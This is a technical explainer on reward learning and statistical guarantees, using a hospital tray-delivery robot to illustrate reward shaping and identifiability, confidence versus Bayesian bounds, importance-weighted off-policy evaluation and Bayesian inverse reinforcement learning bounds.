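# Do statistical guarantees about a learned reward survive distribution shift and demonstrator error?

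## What a guarantee about a learned reward claims

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible. A reward function gives each outcome a score, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one by hand. Reward learning instead estimates the function from people's demonstrations of the task or their judgements of which of two attempts went better. An algorithm then looks for behaviour that scores highly under the estimate. The method is used in robotics, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it as a central framework for fitting large language models to human preferences.

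A learned reward is estimated from limited data, so it will be wrong by some amount. Several bodies of theory bound how much worse the learned behaviour can be as a result. Typically, the guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the learned behaviour is within some margin of the best possible. These results are theorems, so they hold when their assumptions do. Real demonstrators and environments often violate those assumptions, and it then takes some work to determine what the bound still means, if anything.

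### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry meal trays from the kitchen to a ward. The robot can go through a patients' lounge or along a service hall. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (kitchen, lounge, hall, and the ward, where the trip ends), actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also has dynamics, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The only chance event here is that one tray in ten spills, whichever route the robot takes.

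The true reward scores outcomes as the staff want them scored. It is −4 for entering the lounge (the robot wakes people up), −1 for entering the hall, 11 for delivering an upright tray and 1 for delivering a spilled one. A delivery is therefore worth 10 on average.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trip is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a policy's value is its expected return. With γ = 0.9, always taking the lounge has a value of −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Always taking the hall has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the best achievable. Policy loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's value, so the lounge policy has a loss of 3.

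The robot's designers do not have these numbers, so they have to learn the reward from a nurse. They can record the nurse carrying trays and infer a reward from these demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Or they can collect pairwise comparisons by showing the nurse pairs of trips and asking which was better. Both methods need a model of how the nurse's choices depend on the reward. The simplest model assumes that the nurse always takes the best action. A model that allows for mistakes treats the nurse as Boltzmann-rational. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the nurse is. At β = 1, the nurse takes the hall with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), about 0.953, and the lounge on roughly one trip in twenty.

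The usual model for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, has almost the same formula. The probability of preferring a trip with return G₁ to one with return G₂ is σ(G₁ − G₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a hall trip and a lounge trip both deliver an upright tray, the hall trip's return is higher by 3, so the nurse prefers it with probability 0.953 again. Liu and colleagues' survey applies the same model to language models, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

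### Why behaviour never fixes a single reward

No amount of this data can single out the true reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), call this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Later papers call this set the feasible reward set, and often widen it to include rewards under which the behaviour is within a stated margin of optimal. The most extreme member gives everything the same reward, which makes every policy, including the nurse's, equally good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver may well return this constant reward if nothing in the problem rules it out.

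The effect of scaling is easier to see. If we multiply every reward by ten, the hall is worth 80 and the lounge 50. The best route stays the same, but the lounge policy's loss rises from 3 to 30.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 where the trip ends, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

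Take a potential of 2 for the kitchen, 10 for the lounge, and 0 for the hall and the ward.

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to lounge | −4 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 3 |
| Lounge to ward (average) | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −3 |
| Hall to ward (average) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Entering the lounge now earns 3 and entering the hall earns −3. The lounge route is worth 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 and the hall route is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Both values are 2 lower than before, so the gap between them is still 3. A person who compared only the first steps would wrongly conclude that the two rewards lead to opposite choices.

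The reason is that the terms cancel along the trip. The robot gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so only −Φ(kitchen) remains. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), state the general identity that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the potential of the starting state. They also show why the bonus has to be a difference of potentials. In their example, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points, a step forward followed by a step back earns 1 point, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, the step back loses the extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did under the original reward. The result goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*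 by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling and shaping can alter the best policy.

How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the kind of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for the limit of infinite data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can't rule out shaping, or any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. For example, a reward of 10 for every tray, spilled or not, would produce exactly the nurse's behaviour. A demonstrator who never errs leaves much more undetermined. If the nurse takes the hall every time, the lounge might be worth 7.99 or −100.

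Mistakes are informative if the model of them is right, and this is also true of mistakes in comparisons. Noiseless comparisons give only an order, whereas a preference that holds 95.3% of the time also shows a gap of 3. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. What the nurse compares also matters. Comparing whole trips from the kitchen cannot separate the true reward from the shaped one, but comparing parts of trips can. If asked only about the first step, a nurse with the true reward in mind prefers entering the hall, while one with the shaped reward in mind prefers the lounge.

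Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. A learner with infinite data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a correct model of that demonstrator therefore recovers the correct ranking. If the demonstrator is optimal instead, the learner recovers the best policies but generally not the ranking of the rest.

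Both results apply only to the dynamics and discount factor used in learning. At γ = 0.5, the hall is still better under the true reward, by 4 to 1, but the lounge is better under the shaped reward, by 3 to 2. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch used this dependence in 2021 to show that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrow down the possible rewards.

### Value, loss and recovery

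Three claims about a learned reward sound alike and are easy to confuse.

One such guarantee is that the value of a policy is at least v. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute bounds of this type for one policy, the evaluation policy, from records produced by other policies, called behaviour policies. Their method takes the recorded rewards as given, so if those came from a learned reward, the bound applies to the policy's value under that learned reward. Suppose the hospital derives a lower bound of 7 for always taking the hall. The bound is correct under the true reward, which gives a value of 8, but false under the shaped reward, which gives a value of 6, even though both rewards explain the nurse's choices equally well.

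Another claim is that the policy loss is at most e when nobody knows the true reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound this loss using demonstrations. Shaping doesn't change the loss, because it lowers the best value and the policy's own value by the same amount. But Brown and Niekum observe that rescaling the reward can put the loss anywhere from zero to infinity, so they write the reward as a weighted sum of features and require the absolute weights to add up to 1. A loss of 0.05 is meaningful only on that scale. Even with the scale fixed, infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, each with its own loss, so they use a probability distribution over rewards.

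The remaining claim is that the learned reward is close to the true one after n samples, which is a kind of PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definition for policies, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy within ε of optimal after a number of episodes that depends on ε and δ. A similar guarantee for a reward requires a distance between reward functions and a choice of which of the many equivalent rewards is the target. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the target by a least-squares rule and proves a finite-sample error bound for that representative. A small error then means that the learned reward is close to this representative, which may differ from the staff's own scoring as much as the shaped reward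 does.

None of these claims can replace another. The hall can be worth at least 7 while some untried policy is worth 20. A policy's loss can be at most 0.1 even if every available route is terrible. A policy can also have no loss under the true reward when the learned reward is far off, as long as both rewards have the same best route.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" ranges over

The phrase is incomplete until we know what varies. For Thomas and colleagues, and in PAC guarantees, the data vary and the true value of the policy is fixed. If a thousand hospitals each collected their own record of trips in the same way and computed a 95% lower bound from it, at least about 950 of those bounds would be correct. This is a confidence bound, and for a single hospital with one record, it is either correct or incorrect.

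A Bayesian credible bound holds the data fixed and lets the reward vary. It requires a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any data, and a likelihood, the probability of the data under each reward. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior. Suppose the designers consider only two candidates, a strict reward identical to the true one above and a tolerant reward with no penalty for entering the lounge. Under the tolerant reward, the lounge is worth 9 and the hall 8, so a robot that always takes the hall has a loss of 1, compared with 0 under the strict reward.

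They now watch a Boltzmann-rational nurse with β = 1 take the hall on all three trips. The probability of this is 0.953³ = 0.864 under the strict reward and 0.269³ = 0.019 under the tolerant one. With equal priors, the tolerant reward has a posterior probability of 2.2%. The 0.95-value at risk, the loss exceeded in at most 5% of cases, is therefore 0. If they had stopped after two trips, the tolerant reward's posterior probability would have been 7.4% and the bound would have been 1.

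A credible bound can depend heavily on the prior. If the designers start out 99% sure of the strict reward, their 95% credible bound is 0 whenever at least two of the three trips go by the hall. But if the nurse actually has the tolerant reward, that happens 18% of the time, and the bound is wrong each time. A 95% confidence bound can fail in at most 5% of datasets, whichever reward is true. A 95% credible bound is guaranteed to meet that limit only on average over rewards drawn from the prior, and only if the likelihood is right.

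Brown and Niekum's bound contains two probabilities. The level α, say 0.95, is a probability over rewards in the posterior, and the confidence 1 − δ is a probability over the random draws used to approximate that posterior. Neither is a probability over repeated sets of demonstrations. More computing time improves the approximation, but it cannot correct a bad prior or a wrong model of the nurse.

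### The assumptions

The guarantees in this literature rest on some selection from the following.

- Coverage: the data include the situations and actions that the evaluation policy produces. If the nurse never takes the hall, the record has no information about what happens there.
- Demonstrator optimality, or whatever model of error stands in for it. A nurse who takes the hall 95.3% of the time implies a gap of 3 between the routes if β = 1. If β is really 0.5, the same behaviour implies a gap of 6.
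- Known and fixed dynamics. The reward of 10 for every tray matches the true reward only while one tray in ten spills.
- Realizability: the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner searches. A class that scores only deliveries and travel time has no way to express that the robot wakes patients. Steier warns that applying a bound for linear models to arbitrary neural-network features violates this assumption and can produce misleading confidence.
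- Independent samples. Thomas and colleagues' bound treats each trip as a separate draw. Fifty trips on a morning when the lounge was closed are closer to one observation than to fifty.

Which of these "breaks first" has two meanings. It can mean the assumption that practice violates soonest. Demonstrator optimality is an obvious candidate, since Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so the violation is there before anyone has collected a single trip. It can also mean the assumption whose smallest violation is enough to void the bound, so that the number can be wrong more often than δ allows. (A void bound differs from a vacuous one, which is valid but rules out nothing. "The hall is worth at least −4" is vacuous, because no trip can return less than −3.1.)

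The two orderings need not agree. If the spill rate in the hall rises while the lounge stays the same, the assumption of fixed dynamics is false from the first extra spill. But the hall's value at a spill rate of p is 8.9 − 9p, so a bound of 7 remains true until p passes 21%, and the hall remains the best route until p passes 43%. A small error in the discount factor can do more harm. The nurse's behaviour fits a shaped reward with a lounge potential of 1,000 just as well as one with a potential of 10, but a robot that plans with the first reward at γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 goes through the lounge and incurs the full loss of 3. Skalse and Abate found more generally that, under the standard demonstrator models, even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

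## Confidence bounds on a policy from logged data

Suppose the tray robot has spent a month following a policy of taking the lounge on 80% of trips and the hall on 20%. Its designers want to switch to a policy of taking the hall on 90% of trips, but first they want a number that the new policy's value is unlikely to fall below. They have a log of the states, actions and rewards from every trip, and the record of one trip is called a trajectory. High-confidence off-policy evaluation computes this lower bound from the log without running the new policy.

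### Reweighting the trips

The average return in the log estimates the value of the old policy, since four trips in five went through the lounge. To estimate the value of the new one, the designers multiply each trajectory's return by its importance weight, the probability of the trajectory under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For a trajectory with actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T, the weight is

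w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)],

where π_e(a|s) and π_b(a|s) are the probabilities of action a in state s under the evaluation and behaviour policies. The dynamics have dropped out. A tray spills with the same probability whichever policy chose the route, so that probability appears above and below the line and cancels. The designers therefore don't need a model of the hospital.

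A hall trip has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a lounge trip 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Over many trips, the weighted returns average 0.2 × 4.5 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 5 = 7.7, which equals the evaluation policy's value, 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5. The two match for any pair of policies as long as the log can contain every trajectory that the evaluation policy produces. Each trajectory appears in the log with its behaviour-policy probability, which is also the denominator of its weight, so the two cancel and leave the average return under the evaluation policy. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one log but is correct on average.

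Thomas and colleagues first rescale returns to run from 0 to 1. The robot's trips return between −3.1 (a spilled tray by way of the lounge) and 8.9 (an upright one by way of the hall), so a value of 7.7 becomes 0.9. Rescaling keeps a lower bound valid when coverage is incomplete. If the old policy never took the hall, the log has no hall trips to reweight, and the estimate leaves out their share of the value. Since no rescaled return is negative, this omission can only make the estimate too low. The bound may be uninformative, though. If the log contains only lounge trips, the estimate for a policy that always takes the hall is 0, or −3.1 on the original scale, which is the lowest possible return.

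### Why the weights have a long tail

The robot makes one choice per trip. When a trajectory has many choices, its weight is the product of the ratios for each choice. If each of 20 actions is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Suppose a behaviour policy chooses between two actions with a fair coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the evaluation policy always picks the first action. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible action sequences matches the evaluation policy. It has a weight of 2²⁰, and all the others have a weight of 0. A log of 100,000 trajectories has about a 9% chance of containing a match. The estimate is 0 if there is no match, and more than ten times the matching trajectory's return if there is one. The estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but a typical log gives one far from the true value.

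The effective sample size measures this loss. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each trajectory's weight, and it equals the number of trajectories when all the weights are the same. If the evaluation policy in the coin example picks the first action with probability 0.6 instead of always, 100,000 logged trajectories are about as informative as 46,000 from the evaluation policy itself. If the probability is 0.9, they are about as informative as 5. Because of this horizon problem, the method works best for short trajectories or for policies that differ little from the one that generated the data.

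### From weighted returns to a lower bound

A concentration inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. Let X̄ be the average of n weighted returns, μ their true mean (which is the value of the evaluation policy when coverage is complete), and b the largest weighted return possible. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

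μ ≥ X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The penalty is proportional to b because one lucky trajectory with an enormous weight could have inflated the average. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance V:

μ ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here b is divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its influence fades faster as the log grows.

Anderson's inequality does not require b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of n samples below any given level differs from the true fraction by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n). Anderson's bound is the lowest mean consistent with this margin. In effect, it replaces that fraction of the sample, starting with the largest weighted returns, with zeros and then averages the whole sample. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, it replaces 0.43% of the returns, or about 430. The inequality requires identically distributed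 samples, so all the trajectories must come from a single behaviour policy.

Thomas and colleagues instead put a cap on the weighted returns and then apply the empirical Bernstein inequality. They choose a threshold c and replace every weighted return above c with c. Lowering some of the values can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of the capped returns is also a lower bound on μ. The capped returns lie between 0 and c, so c takes the place of b:

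μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are now the average and variance of the capped returns. Nobody has to work out b. The full theorem also allows a different threshold for each trajectory, so the log can mix several behaviour policies.

A high threshold brings back the large penalty, and a low one discards real value. The theorem holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. If many thresholds are tried on the same log and the highest 95% bound is kept, that bound can be wrong more than 5% of the time, because this procedure tends to select a threshold that happened to give too high a bound on that log. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one-twentieth of the trajectories to predict the best threshold and compute the bound from the rest.

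They compared the four inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The log held 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from a mediocre policy, and the evaluation policy was that policy modified toward higher returns. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest in the log was about 316. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, which a ratio of just under 3 at each of the 20 steps is enough to produce.

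| Inequality | What sets the size of the penalty | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return, over √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible weighted return, over n, and the variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest weighted returns in the log | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | Threshold (best at about 100) and the variance | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are vacuous, since no value can be below 0. Both correspond to a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than 10^9.4. The Anderson bound turns 0.43% of the trajectories into zeros, which lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those few hundred trajectories supplied about 70% of the estimate. The capped version keeps most of their contribution, and at a threshold of 100 the penalty for the range is only about 0.009.

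The other test was choosing advertisements in a simulator that Thomas and colleagues fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy picks one of two classes of advertisement and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086. From 2 million trajectories of the existing policy, the capped method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new one, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million trajectories, the bound was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect 2 million trajectories within weeks, but a hospital robot that makes 50 trips a day would need more than a century to collect that many.

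### Searching for a policy and then testing it

A bound that holds with 95% confidence for one policy does not keep that confidence when designers test many. If they test 20 bad policies and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by splitting the log. Their algorithm uses one-fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate policy, preferring candidates that it predicts will pass the test. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the other four-fifths, and returns the candidate if the bound reaches the required performance. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. A candidate that overfits the first part of the log will usually fail the test.

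On mountain car, the capped bound certified an improvement from 900 trajectories, or from 400 when the search used cross-validation to limit overfitting. Another version of the algorithm repeats the procedure as new data arrive. With a permitted error rate of 5%, it wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car and never on the two other problems. The proof does not fully cover this version, because it reuses old test data that can influence the choice of later candidates. The authors judged that the capped bound would be conservative enough to far outweigh the resulting error.

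Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extend the idea to a class of algorithms they call Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The designer then has to build an algorithm a that satisfies

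Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random dataset and "no solution found" counts as acceptable. The requirement applies to the algorithm over all the datasets it might receive. It does not apply separately to the policies that pass. An algorithm that finds no solution in 92% of datasets, returns a good policy in 4% and returns a bad one in 4% satisfies the condition at δ = 0.05, although half of the policies it returns are bad.

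Their demonstration concerns insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Before each meal the patient injects

(blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR,

where CF and CR are personal settings that a doctor has to estimate. In the study, the doctor proposes a range for each setting and the system picks random values from those ranges every day. A whole day is then one choice with a known probability, so the horizon problem does not arise. The algorithm could switch to any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area, so a day's importance weight was either 4 or 0.

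The main reward penalised both high and low blood sugar. A second reward penalised only low blood sugar, which is more dangerous, and a change was required not to worsen this second score. With only 27 candidates, the researchers did not need to hold out data. They tested all the candidates on the same days but ran each test at the stricter level of 0.05/28 (one share for each candidate and one for the current ranges), which kept the chance of any error within 5%.

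In 200 simulated trials, the algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. The same search without the constraint often did, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm could find improvements with three to six months of data. All of this evidence comes from a single simulated patient, and the tests relied on an approximation, Student's t-test, which makes the algorithm only "quasi-Seldonian".

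### Cheaper intervals

The t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. This approximation becomes accurate as the log grows, but more slowly when the weighted returns have a long tail. The bootstrap does not assume normality. It draws trajectories from the log at random, with replacement, until it has a new log of the same size. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to measure error. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, because a rare trajectory missing from the log is also missing from every resample.

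*High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares three confidence bounds on samples from a long-tailed distribution, with 100,000 repetitions and sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The capped 95% bound was never wrong, so it was more cautious than its 95% level requires. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time on small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% at all sample sizes. In the policy experiments, the bootstrap needed as few as 50 trajectories to find an improvement.

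Neither method is always this reliable. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, found that bootstrap bounds from importance weighting were overconfident unless they first rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. In their version of mountain car, each step has a reward of -1, so every unscaled return is negative. Most of the importance weights are close to zero, which pulls the estimate towards 0, a higher return than any real trajectory achieves. After rescaling, the same pull makes the estimate too low, which is the safe direction for a lower bound.

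Another option is to estimate the dynamics from the log and simulate the evaluation policy in that model. This avoids importance weights, which have a long tail, and it works when the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown. But if the model class doesn't include the true dynamics, the estimate converges to the wrong value as the log grows. Hanna and colleagues tested this on a system with linear dynamics, using a model with squared and cubed terms but no linear term. The bound converged to a value that was too low, which is safe, but a different modelling error could have made it too high.

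Even with a suitable class of models, the intervals can be too narrow in small samples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, generate bootstrap logs from an estimated model and prove that the intervals' coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. In their test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. With 50 trajectories from a policy other than the one being evaluated, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 72% of repetitions, compared with 88% for 200 trajectories and 95% for 500. One likely cause of the low coverage is that the simulated logs cannot include events absent from the original log, such as a particular way of falling.

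Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. A model predicts the returns, and the importance weights correct only the errors in its predictions, so when the model is good, the large weights multiply only small errors. If the behaviour probabilities are right, a bad model does not bias the estimate in the limit, but it can add noise. The version that Hanna and colleagues bootstrap gives tight intervals with little data, but again without a guarantee for a finite log.

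Their version is also self-normalised, meaning it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Applied to the returns themselves, this keeps the estimate within the range of returns in the log, but it also introduces a bias. If the log contains a single trip, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trip's return, whatever the new policy is. Small logs therefore pull the estimate towards the old policy's value, and if the new policy is worse, the lower bound can be too high. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, correct for this bias and prove a lower bound that holds for finite logs. Their theorem covers only one-step decisions in which exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0.

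### What the log has to contain

Importance weighting requires the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each action it took. A program that picks advertisements at random can store these probabilities, but a nurse or a doctor has no such numbers to record. Researchers then have to estimate them from the logged choices, and the errors multiply along the trajectory. Overstating the probability ratio by 10% at each of 20 steps makes the weight 6.7 times too large. The capped bound assumes correct weights, so it does not cover this error.

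The log must also include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A missing factor of this kind is a hidden confounder. Suppose a porter chooses the robot's route, and on half of all days the hall is crowded, which lowers the value of a hall trip from 8 to 0. The porter checks for crowds and takes the hall on 90% of quiet days and 10% of crowded ones, but the log does not record crowding. Half of the logged trips use the hall, so evaluating a policy that always takes the hall gives each of them a weight of 2. Nine in ten of those trips were on quiet days, so the estimate converges to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and a longer log only tightens the bound around that value. The policy's actual value is 4, which is worse than the lounge's 5.

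If the log recorded crowds, the weights for hall trips would be 1/0.9 on quiet days and 1/0.1 on crowded ones, and the estimate would converge to 4. There can be no hidden confounder if a program draws every action at random using only what the log records, but if people choose the actions, the log alone can't rule one out. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can verify that the data include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on knowledge of the disease. The method also needs independent trajectories and an environment that does not change after the log is made.

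Gottesman and colleagues studied sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, their learned policy picked one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy was deterministic, so a patient's weight was zero unless the doctors had made the same choice as the policy every time. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, on average only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were not representative, since their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice for a patient in that condition gave only 167 patients a weight above zero.

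One of the self-normalised estimators ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others. The policy's score came only from patients whose doctors had given neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The log had almost no severely ill patients who went untreated, so reweighting could not correct for this difference.

The same hospital database shows the effect of the horizon. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) divided the same patients' stays into steps of different lengths. For one family of learned policies, the effective sample size was between 306 and 341 with eight-hour steps but between 26 and 50 with one-hour steps. These figures depend on approximations, because Sun and Tang had to estimate the doctors' probabilities from the treatment of similar patients and they limited the largest weights.

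A new policy can avoid a collapse in effective sample size by staying close to current practice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes between 705 and 785 for its learned policies, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The method made recommendations only where similar patients seemed to have several reasonable treatments. Gottesman and colleagues also advise researchers to evaluate policies that resemble what doctors already do. Staying close to current practice makes the evidence stronger, but it rules out certifying a policy very different from anything in the log.

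### The reward in the log

The bound applies to the policy's value under whichever reward is in the log. If the designers score the trips with the tolerant reward, which has no penalty for entering the lounge, the lower bound for always taking the lounge approaches 9 with enough data, although the policy's true value is 5. This error doesn't show up in the importance weights or the effective sample size, because neither depends on the reward.

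To turn the result into a bound on the true value, the designers would need to know how much the learned reward overrates the evaluation policy's trajectories on average. If this average overestimate is at most 1, they can subtract 1 from the bound. Off-policy evaluation doesn't provide this number, which tends to be largest for a policy trained to maximise the learned reward, because training favours the trajectories that the reward overrates.

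## Bayesian bounds from demonstrations

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It uses a probability distribution over all the rewards that could explain the demonstrations, instead of taking one reward as given. If the designers can compute a policy's loss under each of these rewards, they can bound the loss without knowing which reward is true.

### Sampling rewards from the posterior

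With only a strict and a tolerant reward to choose between, the hospital's designers could apply Bayes' rule by hand. Brown and Niekum allow infinitely many candidates. The reward of a state s is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features (such as being in the lounge) and w lists their weights. Their prior treats all weight vectors on the chosen scale as equally likely. The likelihood is the Boltzmann-rational model,

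P(D | w) = ∏ exp(cQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(cQ*(s, b)),

where the product runs over the demonstrated pairs of state s and action a, the sum runs over every action b available in s, and Q* is the optimal action value under the weights w. The confidence parameter c is the quantity written as β earlier. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. Because the scale of the weights is fixed, c also has to account for the strength of the demonstrator's preferences. A nurse whose rewards are all ten times as large behaves exactly like one with ten times the c.

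This posterior has no simple formula, so the algorithm draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts at some weight vector, proposes a small change, and solves the task under the new reward to find Q*. The algorithm moves to the new vector if that vector is more probable given the demonstrations. If the new vector is half as probable, the algorithm moves with probability one half and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every 20th of the rest because successive samples are nearly identical, which left about 495 samples.

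They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because very frequent pairs could dominate the likelihood. This does little harm if the demonstrator is perfect, but it discards the frequencies that make mistakes informative. With c = 1, a nurse with the strict reward takes the hall on about 19 trips in 20. Deleting the repeats leaves one hall trip and one lounge trip, which gives the tolerant reward a posterior probability of 81%, whereas the full record would nearly rule it out.

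### From sampled losses to a bound

The evaluation policy can come from anywhere, although the usual choice is the best policy under the most probable reward. The bound on its loss takes five steps:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. Under each one, find the best achievable value and subtract the evaluation policy's value.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Compute a position k in the sorted list.
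5. Return the kth smallest loss.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the 950th smallest loss is a natural estimate of the 0.95-value at risk (VaR), but it will be too low in roughly half of all runs. The algorithm therefore moves further up the list. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true VaR, so the number that do has a mean of Nα = 950 and a standard deviation of √(Nα(1 − α)) = 6.89. Brown and Niekum treat this number as normally distributed. For δ = 0.05, the corresponding normal quantile is 1.645, and

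k = ⌈Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉ = ⌈950 + 11.3 − 0.5⌉ = 961.

The bound is the 961st smallest loss. (An exact binomial calculation gives the 962nd, because the 961st reaches the true VaR with a probability of only about 94%.)

With probability at least 95% over the sampler's random draws, the posterior probability that the policy loss exceeds the bound is therefore at most 5%. With a million samples, the safety margin shrinks as a share of the samples, from 11 places in a thousand to about 359 in a million. The 95% figure assumes independent draws from the correct posterior, so it does not cover a chain that has never reached some region of plausible rewards.

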